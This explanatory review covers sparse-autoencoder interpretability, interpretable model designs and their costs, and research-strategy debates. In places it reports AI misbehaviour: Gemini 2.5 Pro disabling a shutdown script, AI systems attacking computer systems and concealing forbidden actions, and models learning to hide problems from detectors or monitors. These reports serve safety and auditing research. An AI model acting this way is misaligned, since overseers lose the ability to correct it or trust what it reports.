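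The unstable features still covered roughly the same region of the activation space in every run. If several features lie in one plane, two SAEs may both find the plane but represent it with different pairs of directions, just as two people can describe positions on the same map using different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

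This is good evidence that the SAEs are finding something real, but it helps less with interpretation. If only the plane is reproducible, people again face the problem of the mixed apple code. A small average effect also shouldn't reassure an auditor much, because the auditor may be looking for a behaviour that almost never occurs.

Stability is a useful check because it helped to tell a trained network from a random one when readable descriptions did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features were stable, even though some still had high interpretability scores.

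Better training can increase stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs and built a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often, with little loss of reconstruction quality. Even after 10 billion tokens of training alone, about 8% of features were still unstable. An older SAE design had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

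In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung addressed another possible cause, which is that ordinary training lets a feature's encoder weights and dictionary direction point in almost unrelated directions. They required the inner product of the two to equal 1 for every feature. This made SAEs more consistent between seeds and nearly eliminated features that are never active, which made up about 20% of some ordinary SAEs.

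They also warn that apparent stability can be misleading. In their view, an earlier method called archetypal SAEs seemed stable only because the different runs shared their starting values. Even features that are truly stable may be unfaithful, because every run may make the same mistake if the training objective rewards it.

### When a feature has gaps

*Feature absorption* is one such mistake. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found it while studying how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where another feature that responds to "short" was active instead.

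The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "short" as $d_S + d_{\text{short}}$, the sum of a direction for the first letter and one for the word itself, where both have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs both features, with a total activity of 2. But it could instead learn one combined direction:

$$d_S + d_{\text{short}} = \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{d_S + d_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt2}.$$

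The loss is lowest when the "starts with S" feature responds to words that start with S *except* "short". The "short" feature then absorbs the information about the first letter. Only that feature is active on the word "short", with strength 1.41, and the reconstruction is just as good.

Chanin and colleagues checked that the model used the absorbed information. Deleting the "short" feature made the model much less able to name the word's first letter. Deleting only the part of the feature's direction that did not point towards "starts with S" had no significant effect. The model therefore still represented and used the first letter, although the feature named after it was inactive.

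In artificial data, absorption appeared when one feature was active only if another was, but not when the features were independent. Such hierarchies are common in language, since every poodle is a dog. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

This kind of error is particularly bad for someone using features to monitor a model. A deception feature might work on every example an auditor tries, yet fail to activate on deception about financial accounts because a more specific feature has absorbed those cases. The auditor would never find the gap by looking at the texts that activate the deception feature, because the missing cases aren't among them.

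### When a feature points the right way but never becomes active

Most tests of recovery compare directions, but an SAE's encoder decides when a feature is active. Bal (2026) tested both in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal trained SAEs on a tiny model that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions, matched each known feature to the nearest SAE direction, and then deleted the matched SAE feature to see whether the model's output changed.

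In a well-trained SAE, all 22 true features had a close match. For two of them, the matching SAE feature had almost exactly the same direction, ignoring sign, but it was never active when the true feature was present, so deleting it did nothing.

The model stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned one direction for each line, and its ReLU allows only positive activations, so the SAE's feature responded to one member of the pair and never to the other. Better training wouldn't fix this, because the SAE had found the line accurately.

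The same direction was still useful for steering. When Bal set the SAE feature to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, the output for the missing member of the pair rose strongly while other outputs barely changed. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a feature can be used for monitoring, so each use needs to be tested separately.

Bal's audit of a deliberately degraded SAE gave less stable results. At first, 17 of the 22 nearest matches were never active, but these included poor matches that wouldn't normally count as recovered. In a later run, 3 of 18 close matches were inactive. On a public SAE for GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts had a reasonably close match, and one of those 7 was never active. These samples are too small to estimate how common the problem is in large models. But the check takes little compute, because it only requires running examples of a concept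 through the SAE and seeing whether the feature becomes active.

Deleting a feature on ordinary inputs gives better evidence that a model uses it than turning it up to an unusual strength. But a large effect from deletion shows only that the model uses some information along the feature's direction. Chanin and colleagues' experiment was more convincing because they also removed the part they thought was responsible and saw the effect disappear.

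### What people can do with an incomplete dictionary

Despite these problems, researchers can use a feature to form a good hypothesis and then check it with other tests, as in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even an SAE that found only 9% of a model's features could include the one they need.

A direction that reliably changes a model's answer is useful for controlling the model even if the model has no such feature of its own, as long as people measure the side effects. Removing a concept is harder, partly because of absorption. If a feature for the word "short" has absorbed the information about its first letter, deleting the "starts with S" feature would leave that information intact.

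Showing that something is absent is even harder. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. Suppose also that an SAE would reveal a suspicious feature in 30% of models with such a goal and in 5% of models without one. Finding a suspicious feature raises the probability to 40%, which is enough to justify further tests. Finding none lowers it only to about 8%.

Ruling out dangerous behaviour by listing every feature would depend on the second kind of result. It would require a dictionary with no important omissions, features without gaps, accurate descriptions, and a reconstruction error that contains nothing dangerous. Current SAEs fall short on all of these, and the synthetic tests suggest that they are most likely to miss rare features, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to find.

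Auditors can still support narrower negative claims. If they have labelled examples of a known kind of deception, they can measure how often a feature misses it. The feature being inactive is then evidence against that kind of deception in similar texts. But they could also use those labels to train a linear probe, and neither method would rule out a kind of deception that nobody had thought to include in the examples.

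## What does building a model with separated features cost?

SAEs find only some of a trained model's features, so researchers have also tried to build models whose parts are readable from the start. These models usually perform worse or need more computing power. The difference is almost zero for some predictions based on tables of data, but some of these language models need hundreds of times as much computing power.

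### Why there should be a cost

Superposition lets a network behave somewhat like a larger one, so a developer who removes it must either add neurons or accept that the network will not represent some features.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) observed this compression in a small language model trained on children's stories. One of its layers had 8,192 neurons, with only eight active at a time. They trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate it. The smaller layer copied the larger one fairly accurately, but a typical neuron in it drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, which often had unrelated meanings.

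Bricken and colleagues originally thought they could build a language model without superposition if they accepted much worse performance. They tried allowing only a few neurons, or even just one, to be active at a time. This removed the superposition, but neurons could still be polysemantic.

They explain why using a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each text contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

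If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The losses are

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

A polysemantic neuron that is on half the time gives more information than a monosemantic one that is on a quarter of the time, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition. Two polysemantic neurons could identify all four features, because two on–off neurons have four combinations, while a monosemantic model would need three neurons.

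Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture would not produce a fully monosemantic language model, so they turned to SAEs. But they noted that the problem depends on the loss function. If training minimised the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the two neurons in the example would do equally well, each with an error of ½.

### Toy models that became monosemantic for free

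Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used squared error and found that monosemantic networks could perform as well as polysemantic ones. They generated data with 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, and compressed these into 64 numbers. They then trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover the original features.

Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. These neurons had negative biases, so they stayed off unless their input was fairly strong, which probably filtered out interference from other features. Starting training with negative biases reliably produced highly monosemantic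 networks.

In Jermyn and colleagues' experiments, monosemanticity didn't increase the loss, but it required more neurons than features. Extra neurons need extra computing power, and when the researchers tried to save some of that power with simple ways of making the network sparse, the loss rose substantially. Even one neuron per feature could require a huge amount of computing power in a language model, which may have many millions of features.

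Evidence from other networks is mixed. The 2025 review *Unboxing the Black Box* cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity increased with a model's capacity.

### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while restricting the connections between neurons. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually increased the share of zeros until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

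They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, then copies the type of quotation mark to the end of the string.

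Another circuit tracks nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average and could make the model leave out a closing bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in their model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Researchers can therefore still learn something about efficient models by studying an inefficient one.

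Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, while a sparse model's weights are scattered among zeros. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its general-purpose circuits. Gao and colleagues expect better software to make sparse models more efficient, but they think these models can't match ordinary ones even on specialised chips, which would need extra wiring to route each weight individually.

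The models aren't fully readable either. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several neurons that also did other things.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how much of a weight-sparse model people could explain one weight at a time. They deleted a weight, had a language model write a rule for when the deletion matters, and tested the rule on new text. In one of the OpenAI models, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that held up reliably. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, the share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no short explanation.

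Size is another obstacle. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improved both performance and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) described the same limit.

### More neurons, but few active at once

Korznikov and colleagues tried what may be a less demanding approach with the model trained on children's stories. They left its weights dense but let only the eight most active neurons in each layer pass on their signals. The table shows how often a language model's description of a neuron correctly predicted whether a text would activate it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

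| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the ordinary model's loss. Widening the ordinary model did not make it much easier to interpret, so most of the improvement in interpretability came from sparsity.

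Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and found that the loss roughly followed

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is proportional to the number of neurons per layer and $K$ is the number allowed to be active. According to this formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. They point out that mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each token, already use a similar trick to get many more neurons without a proportional increase in computation.

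This is more encouraging than Bricken and colleagues' experience, perhaps because neurons in a very wide network don't have to share features as much. But the models had only five layers and were trained on simple stories. Widening them also had diminishing returns. In the widest model with eight active neurons, 23% of the neurons were almost never active.

### Models built around named concepts

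Developers can also choose the features themselves, as in concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on a list of human concepts. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), strict versions often lose accuracy because the list leaves out information the task requires. Koh and colleagues' x-ray model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, probably because radiologists already knew which concepts mattered. Hybrid versions recover some of the lost accuracy by adding a channel for other information, but then the concepts no longer fully explain the prediction.

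Some of the loss may come from poor training methods. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty that discourages the concept values from carrying unnecessary information about the input. This improved six kinds of concept bottleneck model on three benchmarks. The gains are relative to the same models without the penalty, so they don't show that the cost has disappeared.

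The company Guide Labs used a hybrid design for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits the vector used to predict each token into three parts:

$$h = k + u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k$ comes from a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, $u$ comes from about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The score for each possible token is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to that score.

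The concept module makes up only 4% of the model's parameters, and that share would be smaller in a larger model with the same library. But training it required concept labels for over a trillion tokens, so Madsen and colleagues first had to build an automated system to produce the labels.

They also trained small models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and concluded that the module worsens performance only slightly and that the gap doesn't grow with scale. The evidence for this is a bit weaker than it sounds, because the module made up most of the parameters in the smallest models. That probably made them unusually bad and exaggerated how quickly the gap narrowed in larger models. Steerling-8B's loss was also slightly worse than predicted from the small models, at 2.72 instead of 2.61.

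Steerling-8B's average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of the averages for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This shows that a model built around concepts can be reasonably capable. It doesn't show how much the concepts affected its scores, because the other models also differed in training data and design.

Madsen and colleagues considered removing $\varepsilon$, so that every prediction would depend only on the concepts, but this reduced performance too much. In the finished model, about 88% of the total size of the contributions came through the concept module. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the named ones account for less than 88%.

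Building concepts into the model did not guarantee that they could be used to control it well. Before further training, about a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the model towards them. Short training phases devoted to steering improved control and, in a trial run, barely changed benchmark scores.

### Too much separation

The best amount of separation may lie somewhere in the middle. Liu, Thermos and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement*, studied image models that separate content, such as the position of an arm, from style, such as colour and texture. They changed one or two design choices at a time and measured the correlation between the two representations. A lower correlation means more separation. For a model that locates parts of the body in fashion photographs, the results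 were as follows:

| Version | Content–style correlation | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Different decoder | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Different decoder, fewer constraints on content | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Original | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Looser link between content and style | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| No training for consistency when images change | 0.76 | 0.47 |

Accuracy was highest at a moderate level of separation, but each change also affected the model in other ways, so separation may not be the cause. In a model that outlines parts of the heart in medical scans, for example, a new decoder raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.75 while barely changing the correlation. With all the available labels, every version of the heart model did about equally well.

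Liu and colleagues warn that forcing more separation can also hurt interpretability, but their evidence is mixed. They judged interpretability by eye, checking whether different objects appeared in different parts of the content representation. The most separated version of the body model was harder to interpret. Yet removing the content constraints from the body and heart models also made them harder to interpret, so some strict constraints can help.

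### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without testing for one. For example, Rudin criticizes a diagram from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The diagram has no numbers on its axes and isn't based on any data.

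Rudin's best-known counterexample concerns COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

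Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved predictions significantly.

But Rudin makes this argument mainly for structured data with meaningful features. A table with columns for age and prior offences already has separated features, because people chose and recorded them. A language model has to find its own features in raw text, which is why separating them takes more demanding methods. Rudin thinks image models can also be interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy, but acknowledges that interpretable models can require a lot of expertise and difficult computation. The argument is a good reason to measure any lost accuracy and extra work in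 each case rather than assume there is none.

### The cost of extracting features afterwards

An SAE requires extra computation from the researchers who train it, but not from the model's users. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors to train SAEs for one layer of 512 neurons. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 features, which takes about 134 million weights in the encoder and decoder combined. Researchers who want to cover other layers or models have to train new SAEs.

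They also get a less complete result, because the SAE has reconstruction error and misses some features. Korznikov and colleagues could check the features directly, since they knew which neurons their sparse model used. They gave an SAE the correct number of features and sparsity level, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output direction and the SAE's closest match was only 0.465. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Even under these favourable conditions, extraction missed much of the structure readable directly from the sparse model.

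With either approach, people or other AI systems still have to interpret the results. A sparse circuit can take a researcher a day to interpret, and SAE features also need descriptions and tests.

As a compromise, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between their activations. Researchers can then study the sparse model while everyone else uses the ordinary one, which is more efficient. In an early test, the team changed the sparse model's record of whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. When translated to the ordinary model, this change made that model much more likely to close the string with the other kind. To save computing power, the team suggests training such models only on narrow but important subjects, such as deception.

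### When the cost is worth paying

A large penalty can be acceptable for a research model, because its purpose is to produce knowledge. Researchers can use a small sparse model to test interpretability methods against known features, or to discover mechanisms to look for in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of such models, up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

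Building an interpretable model can also be worthwhile when mistakes would be very harmful and a simpler model is nearly as good. Rudin argues that avoiding a flawed model is worth an analyst's extra time when the model affects bail or medical treatment. But if an interpretable model misses more cancers, doctors need some reason to think they will catch enough of its errors to make up for the difference.

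The cost is much harder to justify for leading general-purpose models. A developer that spent a hundred times more on computing to separate a model's features could have used that money to build a far more capable ordinary model. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to reach the frontier. Even a 10% loss in performance could drive away customers, and many of the benefits of a safer model would go to people who aren't customers. A design like Steerling-8B's has a better chance if its cost stays small, but nobody has shown that it does for a leading model.

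Rudin points out that companies can profit from selling opaque models without bearing the consequences of individual mistakes. She proposes two rules for high-stakes uses. One would ban an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. The other would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are, so that others can judge whether the opacity is worthwhile. Neither rule would make developers give up performance, so neither would change leading language models much while interpretable ones remain weaker. A rule that forced all developers to accept the same loss of performance would reduce the competitive disadvantage of building interpretable models, but only among the developers it covered.

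## How should weak performance results affect research priorities?

Weak performance results are a good reason to spend less effort on general improvements to SAEs, but a much weaker reason to stop trying to understand models' internals. Researchers disagree about how far priorities should shift, partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because they have different views of how science progresses.

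### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

When SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, Smith and colleagues were disheartened but didn't think the result was enough to change direction. They changed direction because other groups were also getting disappointing results when using SAEs for other kinds of probing, for steering, and for *unlearning*, which means removing knowledge from a model. The few clear successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find compelling cases where they beat simple methods.

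The team thought the field's heavy investment in SAEs made most sense if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability research. Once that looked unlikely, the investment was harder to justify, even though SAEs were still useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. The team kept SAEs as a tool and moved on to other work, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models that reason before they answer.

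In December 2025, the team turned this into a general strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team, and seven colleagues gave up on the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. They would instead choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and judge their progress by measurable tasks.

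The researchers were partly reacting to their own experience. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between an SAE's reconstruction error and its sparsity, and felt they had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. Zero error would have been fantastic but wasn't realistic, and nobody knew what people could do with a slightly smaller error.

They learned much more from trying to use SAEs for something. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that SAEs had done well at discovery but worse than simple methods at detecting or changing known concepts. Peng and colleagues concluded much the same.

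### Proxy tasks and Goodhart's law

The strategy starts from what the team calls a *North Star*, a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when people test them. Researchers can't test their methods on models that don't exist yet, so they choose a *proxy task* they can measure today. For this goal, the proxy task could be to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model. Google DeepMind suggests checking a proxy task by asking whether success would make you believe you were closer to the North Star.

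The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. For example, it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they had answered the question without examining the model's activations.

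Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as control. Examples include auditing games and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. A researcher who predicts this correctly has some evidence of understanding the model.

But proxy tasks are vulnerable to *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The team's example is a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

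A little algebra shows why this happens even when nobody cheats. Suppose a method's score is $S = V + Q$, where $V$ is its real value and $Q$ comes from quirks of the test. If the two are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected real value of a method with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_Q^2}\, s,$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_Q^2$ are the variances of $V$ and $Q$. If value and quirks vary equally, only half of the winner's lead is real. As researchers copy the best ideas from each other, their methods become more similar in real value, so quirks decide more of the ranking. A proxy can therefore be useful at first and misleading later.

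In the artificial tests described earlier, SAE designs that explained about the same share of the variance recovered very different numbers of true features.

In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Amer (2026) supports the new strategy but considers Goodhart's law its central unsolved problem. The DeepMind team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the real goal, and to replace the proxy if it does. Amer asks how researchers would know that it had diverged. A partial answer is to keep a second, more demanding test that nobody optimises for. If scores on the proxy keep rising while results on the second test stay flat, the proxy has probably stopped tracking the real goal.

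That wouldn't reveal a problem that appears only in future models. One commenter on the DeepMind post gave the example of prefilling, one of the three best tools in AuditBench, which may work only because current models don't recognise it. The commenter suggested training a model to recognise prefilling, then checking whether methods that read activations hold up better. A test like this could change which tools look most promising.

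### The case for curiosity

In another comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that people make important discoveries by asking in advance which research will have the most impact. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them. Ngo also worried that much of AI safety had become "marginalist", pursuing small improvements instead of trying to solve the main problem.

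Ngo later regretted the word because it combined two complaints. One was that some researchers no longer try to make models safer and mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians. The other was that those who do try tend to take an engineering approach, while Ngo wanted more science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Ngo thought pragmatic interpretability was at least nominally engineering and more principled than most of the work Ngo had criticised, but feared it would drift towards persuasion.

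Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress comes from such incremental approaches, and that they can greatly reduce the risk from AI without solving the whole problem. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and thinks some of the field should pursue it. But the team expects too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it.

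Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the DeepMind post with the story of Galileo. Galileo built a telescope, which the Venetian Senate valued because it showed distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because people can now take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is.

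A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious but hoped to help answer the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay to explain that Galileo was interested in whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The corrected story is a better guide for interpretability because Galileo had a question that observations could help answer. He had also already shown that the telescope worked by using it to view ships, which people could later see for themselves. Researchers who explore a model with SAEs need a similar way to check that the SAEs work.

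These historical examples show that curiosity can bring enormous benefits, but not how often it does, because few people remember the scientists whose curiosity led nowhere. Potts's list of fields that people once dismissed, such as number theory before modern encryption, has the same problem.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its audit, explored interesting behaviours freely with features, probes and steering until it thought it understood them. Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before that, and was wary of focusing on them too early. The DeepMind team considers this approach unusually successful, but thinks it worked partly because Lindsey's team had very good judgement and was studying new behaviour that few others had examined. DeepMind's team therefore still advises most researchers to set themselves stricter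 limits.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published a few days after the DeepMind post. Gao compares ordinary experiments on a model to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message reveals a little, and the programmer can easily misunderstand what the program is doing. A debugger shows the program's internal state and can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will fail on a new kind of model.

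Gao thinks ambitious research can get feedback. One possible test is to write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanations to predict the activations, and run the model on the predictions. If the explanations are good enough, the model should perform as well as before. Another test checks whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to work up to the strict ones.

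Researchers have made progress on this measure. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao says, because the team built those models to be readable.

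A commenter objected that no person could understand a large model completely, because the world is very detailed and a capable model contains much of that detail. Even a complete answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines it. The commenter saw little reason not to call ambitious researchers' work pragmatic if they will settle for answers that are only quite reliable.

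Another commenter thought a real difference would remain. If developers train a model until a detector stops reporting a problem, the model may learn to hide the problem from the detector, whereas someone who understands the cause might be able to fix it. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* similarly questions whether pragmatic work could change the overall situation as much as ambitious work, which might one day guarantee that a model honestly reports its beliefs.

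The disagreement is therefore partly about how to compare a small chance of a huge benefit with a large chance of a moderate one. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised Nanda's change of view as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". A 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 has the same expected value as a 50% chance of one worth 10. Nobody can measure these quantities for interpretability, so reasonable people with the same evidence can choose different research.

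Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field should never have committed so heavily to mechanistic interpretability. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities, and in a comment on the DeepMind post, he called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He partly blamed a culture of "genius worship" and gave Olah as the example.

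Hendrycks deserves some credit for his early scepticism. But the results count against SAEs and complete reverse-engineering much more than against looking inside models, since linear probes and steering vectors, which often beat SAEs, also work on a model's activations.

Potts is more optimistic about the field but also wants to see results. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the model's post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature. Potts says a real contribution from interpretability would have been convincing evidence that the field can help with safety. Potts advises researchers to study phenomena that people care about and produce more concrete improvements, but also to do deeper theoretical work and rely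 less on AI safety as a justification.

### Can practical tests crowd out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by Yogesh, argues that pragmatic interpretability could combine the disadvantages of both approaches. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but still have to compete with people who simply adjust prompts. If only the practical score counts, a project that taught researchers something about the model will end if a better prompt outperforms it.

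Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, which use a language model to translate activations into text. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which explanation, and that the translator might describe something the activation doesn't contain. Yogesh concludes that the method doesn't provide real understanding and may be unsafe to rely on for monitoring, and thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the practical score.

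The risk is real, but researchers can separately measure whether a method improves an audit and whether it helps people predict what the model will do, then report both results for the same project. The two aims also depend on each other. For example, the steering result for Sonnet 4.5 would have been more useful if the researchers had known exactly what their directions represented.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes pursuing both aims by training AI assistants to understand other models. In one such system, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder must answer questions about the model's behaviour using only that list. The essay argues that sparse features are good because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition.

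If that is right, researchers should test the benefit to people directly. They could give two groups equally accurate answers, show only one group the list of concepts, and compare how well each group notices the assistant's mistakes. They could also train the assistant to improve people's performance, although this might teach it to be persuasive instead of accurate.

### Changes of position in 2026

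Anthropic's team has now moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science, including developing new ways to describe what models do at different levels of abstraction.

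Lindsey's reasons come more from new needs than from poor benchmark results. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who only read what it writes may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. These are reasons to look inside models whether or not SAEs turn out to be the best method.

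The move also affects DeepMind's argument from a year earlier, which was about what one additional researcher should work on given what everyone else is doing. When another leading team takes up pragmatic work, that somewhat weakens the case for adding another pragmatic researcher and strengthens the case for protecting some long-term research.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, questions whether researchers need to extract features at all. It argues that people misread the classic evidence for superposition and that the neurons of modern networks are mostly readable as they are. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata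 started had judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

If Cammarata is right, much of the work on SAEs addressed a problem that better network designs and better tools for reading neurons would have solved. But Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Readable neurons would also have to pass the tests that SAE features often failed. Researchers should check whether the descriptions predict the effect of changing a neuron, and whether the same method finds equally readable neurons in a random network.

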